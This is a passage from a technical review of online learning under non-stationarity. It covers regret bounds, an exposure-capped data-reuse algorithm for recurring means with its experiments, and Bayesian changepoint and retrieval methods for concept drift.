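With strongly convex losses, finding a point again adds little regret, because the regret for each segment is logarithmic and does not depend on d. Knowing the pool in advance would not remove the remaining term. Suppose the loss is (x − s)², where s is +1 or −1 at random in each segment. The learner knows both possible points but not which one comes next, so it loses a constant amount on average in the first round of every segment, for a total of order k.

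With general convex losses, random data can produce the same effect throughout a segment. If the losses are linear with random signs, then by the end of a segment of length L, one of the points −1 and +1 will be ahead by about √L by chance. The learner cannot predict which, so its regret is of order √L per segment. With k + 1 equal segments, the total is of order √(kT).

*Online Convex Optimisation* (Pasteris, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) matches this limit with an algorithm called RESET. It runs a base learner at each of about log₂ T levels and restarts the one at level i every 2^i rounds. RESET blends the learners' choices, giving more weight to levels that have done better since their last restart. For every division of the run into segments, its regret is of order Σ√L, where L is the length of a segment, and RESET does not need to know the division in advance. For 10,000 rounds in eleven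 equal segments, the sum is 332. If one segment takes 9,000 rounds and the other ten take 100 each, it is 195.

Earlier methods had an extra factor of √(ln T), about 3 in this example. But the proof for RESET multiplies the sum by more than 13, so its guarantee is weak in short runs.

The table hides one possible benefit of memory because it treats the size of the decision problem as a constant. For a list of n experts, RESET's regret per segment is of order √(L ln n). Memory can reduce how often ln n appears in the bound, as it does for bounded losses in general, but it cannot improve how regret grows with k and T.

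### A mean that keeps returning

In all these problems, the learner sees the loss function after each round, so it can compute the loss of any point it might have chosen. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a learner that observes only the current mean plus random noise of standard deviation σ. The mean changes k times among m values, and the learner must predict it before each observation. Its regret is the sum of the absolute differences between its predictions and the true means.

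One of their examples is a cloud computing company that forecasts demand. When large groups of users connect or disconnect, demand rises or falls by a fixed amount, and the same combinations of users come back later. The company doesn't know when the combination changes or which one is active.

Gafni and colleagues compare two idealized learners. The first is told when the mean changes and starts a new average after each change. An average of j observations has an error of about σ/√j, so the errors add up to about σ√L over a segment of length L, and to about σ√(kT) over T rounds split into k equal segments. The second learner is also told which of the m values is active and averages all earlier observations of that value, which reduces the total to about σ√(mT). With 10,000 rounds, 100 changes and four values, the totals are about 1,000σ and 200σ, so ideal reuse lowers regret by a factor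 of five.

### How stored data become contaminated

A real learner has to find the changes itself. Gafni and colleagues' algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), uses odd-numbered rounds to decide which data belong together and even-numbered rounds to estimate the mean. This keeps noise that influenced the grouping from also biasing the estimate.

To detect changes, the algorithm considers every way of splitting the data since its last restart into an earlier and a later part. It compares their averages using

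√(ab/(a + b)) × |difference between the averages| / σ

where a and b are the numbers of odd-numbered rounds in the two parts. If the result exceeds a threshold for some split, the algorithm stores the old data as a completed block and starts a new one.

Suppose σ = 1 and the mean is 0 for 80 rounds, 1 for 20 rounds and then 10. The first change gives about √(40 × 10/50) = 2.8, well below the threshold of about 6.1, so the algorithm probably misses it. It detects the jump to 10 almost at once. The stored block then consists mostly of data from when the mean was 0, but its average is about 0.2. If the mean later returns to 0, using this block will pull the estimate upwards.

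Better analysis afterwards cannot fully prevent this, because even a method that sees the whole run and knows both means cannot always locate the change between them. If the means differ by a tenth of σ, Gafni and colleagues' bound implies that every method has, for some change time, at least a 3.4% chance of putting 100 or more observations on the wrong side of the change.

Similar errors do much less harm in MPP. Its stored posteriors also contain some weight from before the learner noticed a switch, but this doesn't change the experts' predictions. If a returning expert has only half the weight it should have, the learner loses at most an extra ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats. In the noisy problem, the stored data determine the prediction, so an error in them can do harm in every round that uses them.

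### Limiting the use of each block

Before reusing a block, the algorithm compares that block's average with the current block's, using the same formula it uses to detect changes. It predicts with the average of all the even-numbered observations in the current block and the blocks that pass this test. The test reliably rejects blocks from a different value once the current segment is long enough, but it cannot remove slight contamination from a block it accepts.

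The algorithm therefore also limits each block's influence. Whenever a block contributes to an average of W observations, its exposure increases by 1/W. A block that always appears in averages of 200 observations gains 0.005 exposure per round. Once the exposure reaches a fixed cap, which Gafni and colleagues set at 4, the algorithm stops using the block.

This also limits the harm from contamination. In the example, the block contributes 50 observations with an average error of 0.2, for a total error of 10. Across all later rounds when the mean is 0, it can add at most 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 to the regret, however long the run lasts. The extra 1 allows for the last increase before the block retires. Newer blocks with the same mean replace it, so the learner still has enough data to average.

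Without the cap, the algorithm can fail badly. Gafni and colleagues constructed a case in which the mean first alternates between 0 and 1 too quickly for the detector to catch, leaving many small blocks with averages near one half. Later, the mean is mostly 0 for long stretches. The test keeps accepting the old blocks because they are too small to provide enough evidence to reject them. It rejects the larger, cleaner blocks from other long stretches, even though their averages differ only slightly. The same contaminated data therefore enter the estimate repeatedly, with little clean data to dilute them.

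The regret then grows almost as fast as T^(5/8) instead of √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 5,600 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. The example shows that this algorithm needs the cap, though a different method might control contamination differently.

### How often the mean may change

If the noise and the distances between the means are fixed, the algorithm's regret is of order √(mT) + k√m, up to logarithmic factors. This matches ideal reuse when k is at most about √T, which is 1,000 changes in a million rounds. When k is about √T, the learner that restarts after every change has regret of order T^(3/4), compared with √T for reuse.

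The limit does not come from a weakness of the algorithm. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two of the means. Under mild conditions, Gafni and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of at least the order of

the larger of (σ²/Δ) k ln(T/k) and σ√(mT)

The second expression remains even if the learner is given all the change times, because it still has to estimate the m means. The first expression remains even if the learner is given the means and their order, because it needs about (σ²/Δ²) ln(T/k) observations to detect a change reliably and makes errors of about Δ until then. This expression has the same form as the k ln(T/k) term for locating switches in the expert problem. With σ = Δ = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 changes and four means, the first expression is about 46,000 and the second 2,000, so perfect memory could remove only a small part of the regret.

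The advantage of memory also depends on how the learner's errors are penalized. With squared errors, estimating a mean from scratch adds only about σ² ln L to the regret over a segment of length L, much as with strongly convex losses. Most of the regret then comes from locating the changes, so memory matters less. In simulations with 512 segments, Gafni and colleagues found that the percentage saved by reuse fell steadily as they moved from absolute to squared errors, but some benefit remained.

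They also outline a version for means that are vectors in d dimensions, with an estimation term of order σ√(dmT). The method's efficiency is consistent with the planted-clique result because the means here stay a fixed distance apart, so the learner can distinguish them after enough observations. In the clique construction, the comparator's two points move closer together as the problem grows, and the bias that distinguishes them is spread over many blocks.

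### Tests with simulated and recorded noise

Gafni and colleagues ran simulations with four means and √T/4 segments, increasing T from about 4,000 to a million. Regret grew as T^0.725 when the algorithm restarted after each alarm, and as T^0.540 when it reused data. It grew as T^0.490 for the idealized learner, which is given the times of the changes and which value is active but must still estimate each value. These exponents are close to the theoretical 3/4 and 1/2. However, the simulations used thresholds chosen in separate trial runs. The compatibility threshold was about 11 times lower than the one in the theorem, and the detection threshold was about half as high.

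Another simulation used the theorem's thresholds and varied how much of the early data was contaminated. Compared with unlimited reuse, the cap of 4 raised regret by 13.6 with clean data and lowered it by 241 when 40% of the early data came from the wrong mean.

They used recorded data from an electronic nose, a device with 62 gas sensors, which measured three concentrations of the chemical diacetyl over a year. They trained a model to convert the readings into concentrations, tuned the methods on later days and tested them on 21 further days. One competitor, CONDOR, stores earlier models and weights them by their recent accuracy, much as one would weight experts. The table gives the average error over 500 random orderings of the data.

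| Method | Treatment of old data | Error (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure-Capped Reuse | averages compatible blocks, up to the cap | 0.091 |
| Moving average | gives older readings less weight | 0.112 |
| Same detector without reuse | starts again after each alarm | 0.117 |
| CONDOR | combines stored models | 0.119 |

Reuse lowered the error by 22% compared with starting again. In a similar test on processor usage data from Amazon's cloud service, it lowered regret by 17%.

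In both tests, Gafni and colleagues chose when conditions changed and when earlier ones returned. The results therefore show that reuse can work despite real noise, but not how often real conditions recur closely enough for reuse to help. Gafni and colleagues did not test MPP or the Forget-me-not Process, which also stores trained models.

Comparing every possible split and every stored block takes longer as the run goes on. In one simulation, testing only a small selection of splits reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of 15 and raised regret by about 4%.

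### Bayesian methods that restart or retrieve

Gafni and colleagues' detector commits to a decision about when the mean has changed, whereas a Bayesian learner can keep several possibilities open. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) computes a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of rounds since the last change. In each round, the run length either grows by one or, if a change occurs, returns to zero. The learner has a separate model for each run length, trained only on the data since that possible change, and averages the models' predictions.

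If the chance of a change is the same in every round, Adams and MacKay's method does the same calculation as the restarting version of Fixed Share, with a statistical model as the base learner. Like that version, it has to relearn a returning regime, starting from the original prior, because it assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent.

*Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (2020) describes a less drastic response to a change, in which the learner keeps its latest posterior but broadens it so that new data can move it more easily. This helps if the new regime resembles the one that just ended. If an older regime returns, the learner still has to adapt to it starting from what it learned in the latest one.

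A Bayesian learner can also infer which past observations belong to the current regime, even if they are not consecutive. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, recommend this approach for regimes that repeat, and tracking the run length (the time since the last change) for those that do not. But the number of ways to choose past observations doubles each round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds, whereas the number of possible run lengths grows by only one per round.

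Each such choice is a list of rounds to include or leave out, like a circadian in the specialist account of MPP. The two-state Markov prior reduces all circadians to two weights per expert. Here, each selection of past data trains a different model, so the learner cannot merge the selections in the same way and in practice has to discard most of them.

Storing one model per regime keeps the number of models manageable. In the bandit method by Naghdi and Baheri, a rise in the squared prediction errors triggers an alarm. The learner then calculates how probable the recent observations are under each stored regime. It reloads the best match if the probability is high enough and otherwise creates a new regime. This lets the learner return to an old regime quickly, but it depends on recognizing regimes correctly. Data that arrive between a change and the alarm can also end up in the wrong regime's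 record. Gafni and colleagues' cap is meant to limit this kind of contamination.

*Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Du, 2025) avoids identifying regimes. It trains a small neural network on each new example together with the most similar ones in a store of recent examples. This raised average accuracy from 83.8% to about 84.5% on a stream of Australian electricity prices, but did not improve it on noisy data about flight delays. Du did not test training on random past examples, so the gain on the electricity data may come partly from extra training rather than from choosing similar examples.
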